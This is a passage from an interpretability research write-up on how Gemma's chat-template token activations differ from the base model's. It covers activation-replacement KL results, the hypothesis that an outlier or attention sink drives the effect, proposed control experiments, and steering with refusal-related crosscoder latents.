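The table compares the template replacement with other mixtures. The latents come from the BatchTopK crosscoder. The researchers took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norm difference, split them in half by that score, and added each half's chat directions to the base activations. Values marked "about" are calculated from the percentage reductions in the paper.

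| Input to the chat model's later layers | Full replies | Tokens 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Base activations only | 0.282 | 1.047 |
| Base plus the lower half of the latents | 0.267 | about 0.98 |
| Base plus the upper half of the latents | 0.230 | about 0.52 |
| Base, with chat activations at template tokens | 0.239 | 0.507 |
| Base plus all the crosscoder's latents | about 0.12 | about 0.23 |

The template replacement lowers the divergence by 52% over tokens 2 to 10 and by 15% over full replies. The researchers describe this as equal to or slightly better than the result for the most chat-specific half of the latents. The table supports this for the early tokens, but over full replies that half of the latents does slightly better, at 0.230.

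The setup in the first row is already closer to the chat model than the base model is. The divergence between the two complete models is 0.482 over full replies and 1.69 over tokens 2 to 10. The chat model's later layers therefore remove about 40% of the difference even when they receive only base activations, and the template replacement acts on the rest.

Much of that remainder remains after the replacement, especially later in the reply. If a reply had 300 scored tokens and matched both averages, the divergence would fall by 52% on the first nine and by only about 11% on the rest. One likely reason is that reply tokens with base activations make up a growing share of the text the model can attend to.

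The template replacement and the upper half of the latents may restore different information even though their scores are similar. The replacement restores everything at a few tokens, including what the crosscoder fails to reconstruct, while the latents restore selected directions at every token where they fire. Combining the two would test how much they overlap. The divergence over tokens 2 to 10 would stay near 0.5 if they restored the same information, and should fall well below that if they restored different information.

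The researchers also repeated their causal experiments on 700,000 tokens of chat logs whose replies Gemma had not written and found qualitatively similar results.

### Evidence without a dictionary

A distorted dictionary could assign too many latents to template tokens, but it could not change the result of the replacement experiment, which uses only the models' own activations. The chat model's behavior therefore depends on how its template activations differ from the base model's. This doesn't validate the roughly 54 latents that fire mostly on template tokens, because the crosscoder could still describe that difference badly.

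Research on safety training independently supports the importance of these tokens. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied the template region, the fixed text between the user's message and the reply. In Gemma's format, this region has five tokens, from end_of_turn to the newline after "model". They found that safety-related decisions rely heavily on information gathered there, and that this pattern is widespread across chat models. They also report that reducing this reliance is a promising way to make models more robust.

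A decision to refuse depends on what the user asked, so a component that is the same in every conversation cannot supply the information needed to make it. The finding by Leong and colleagues therefore fits the view that template tokens store information about the request better than it fits a purely mechanical explanation. But the finding covers only safety, whereas the template latents in Gemma also respond to jokes, requests for detail and requests to rewrite a text.

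### Why an outlier could produce the same result

Replacing a whole activation also replaces its norm and any tendency to attract attention. Suppose a turn marker is an attention sink only in the chat model. A head in a later layer gives the marker 80% of its attention, and because the marker's value vector is almost zero, the head's output comes almost entirely from the tokens that receive the other 20%. With the base model's activation at the marker, the head might give the marker only 10%. The other tokens would then receive 90%, and the head's output would be 4.5 times as large. Restoring the chat activation would return the output to its normal size and improve the predictions, even if the marker held no information about the user's request.

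Outliers can strongly affect a model's predictions. When Delisle and Tan deleted the variation along PC1, perplexity (the exponential of the prediction loss) rose by 20% in Gemma 2 2B. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the loss rose from 2.578 to 8.443, which multiplied perplexity by about 350.

Even in Gemma, where the effect is smaller, the deletion increases error on ordinary text by 0.184 per token. The template replacement reduces the distance from the chat model's predictions by 0.043 per token over full replies and 0.540 over tokens 2 to 10. The deletion effect is large compared with the full-reply figure, but the comparison is only rough because the two measures differ.

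As with the crosscoder's latents, an outlier can explain the template result only if it differs between the models at one of the replaced tokens. If the BOS outlier is the same in both models, the base activations already contain it.

### Replacing PC1 and the rest separately

A more informative experiment would split the replacement in two. With $v_1$ as the unit vector along PC1, the part of the difference that lies along PC1 is

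$$\delta = v_1\big(v_1 \cdot (h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}})\big)$$

One run would use $h^{\text{base}} + \delta$ at template tokens, which takes only the PC1 component from the chat model. Another would use $h^{\text{chat}} - \delta$, which takes everything except that component. All other tokens would keep their base activations in both runs. Over tokens 2 to 10, the full replacement lowers the divergence by 0.540, so the possible results are:

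| Reduction from PC1 alone | Reduction from the rest alone | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0.54 | Near 0 | An outlier along PC1, possibly acting as a sink |
| Near 0 | Near 0.54 | Something other than this outlier |
| Well below 0.54 | Well below 0.54 | The later layers need both parts together |

As with PC1 removal, the researchers should compute PC1 from conversations. They should also repeat the first run with a random direction instead of PC1. This change should have almost no effect.

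Normalization makes the run without PC1 harder to interpret. Suppose the chat activation at a marker has an outlier of size 3,000 and other content of size 100, and the base activation has no outlier. Without the outlier, normalization before the next attention block makes the other content about 30 times as large as it normally is in the chat model. A poor result could then come from this change in scale, even if the content is important.

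The run with PC1 alone combines the outlier with the base model's other content, which produces a vector with a cosine similarity of about 0.999 to the true chat activation. If this run succeeds, it would show that the outlier is enough to improve the predictions, but the rest of the chat activation could still matter because later layers may use small differences.

### Separating the constant part from the conversation

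A large reduction from the rest alone would not prove that template tokens store information about the request either. The remaining difference could be the same in every conversation, for instance because the base model never learned to process the turn markers. Its activations at those tokens might disrupt the chat model's later layers, and substituting any normal chat activation would prevent this.

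Researchers could test this by replacing each template activation with the chat model's average activation at that position in the template, computed over many other conversations. The average keeps whatever is constant, including an outlier in any direction, but removes most of the information about the particular request. If the divergence over tokens 2 to 10 fell from 1.047 to about 0.51, the constant part would be enough to explain the result. If it fell only to 0.9, most of the improvement would depend on the conversation.

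Average activations are a better replacement than activations from one other conversation. For example, activations taken after a harmful request might push the model towards refusing a harmless one, so a poor result would reflect both the loss of correct information and the effect of wrong information.

An even simpler check is to replace only the three template tokens before the user's message. If that improved the predictions, the cause would have to be constant across messages, because activations at these tokens can't depend on text that comes later. Replacing only the five tokens after the message would show how much of the effect comes from positions where the model could have stored the request. BOS should again be tested in a separate run.

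None of these runs requires training a dictionary. The researchers estimate that their full set of KL experiments took about three hours per model on one H100 GPU for each crosscoder.

### Adding a single latent's direction

Steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs, tests a latent's content more directly than replacing whole vectors. Minder and colleagues steered the Gemma chat model with two refusal latents on the harmless question "How do I make cheese?" At every token of the input, they changed the layer-13 activation to

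$$h^{\text{chat}} + \alpha\, m_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

where $m_j$ is the highest strength they had observed for latent $j$ and $\alpha$ sets the intensity. With latent 70149, which fires on requests for harmful instructions, the model said it could not provide instructions and mentioned safety precautions. With latent 20384, which fires on stereotypes, it warned that stereotypes are harmful. In both cases it then began to answer the question anyway.

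The two directions produced different reasons for refusing, which would be surprising if both latents only reconstructed an outlier. But the evidence comes from one prompt, and latent 20384 needed an intensity of 5, far above its normal range. Also, neither latent fires mainly on template tokens, and the researchers added the directions to the whole input.

Latent 4622, which responds to requests for detail and has a template share of 93%, would be a better latent to test. Researchers could ask for a one-sentence recipe and add the latent's direction only at the five template tokens after the request, at a strength the latent reaches in normal use. A longer recipe would be evidence that the chat model gets the requested level of detail from those tokens, particularly if a random direction of the same magnitude did not lengthen the recipe.
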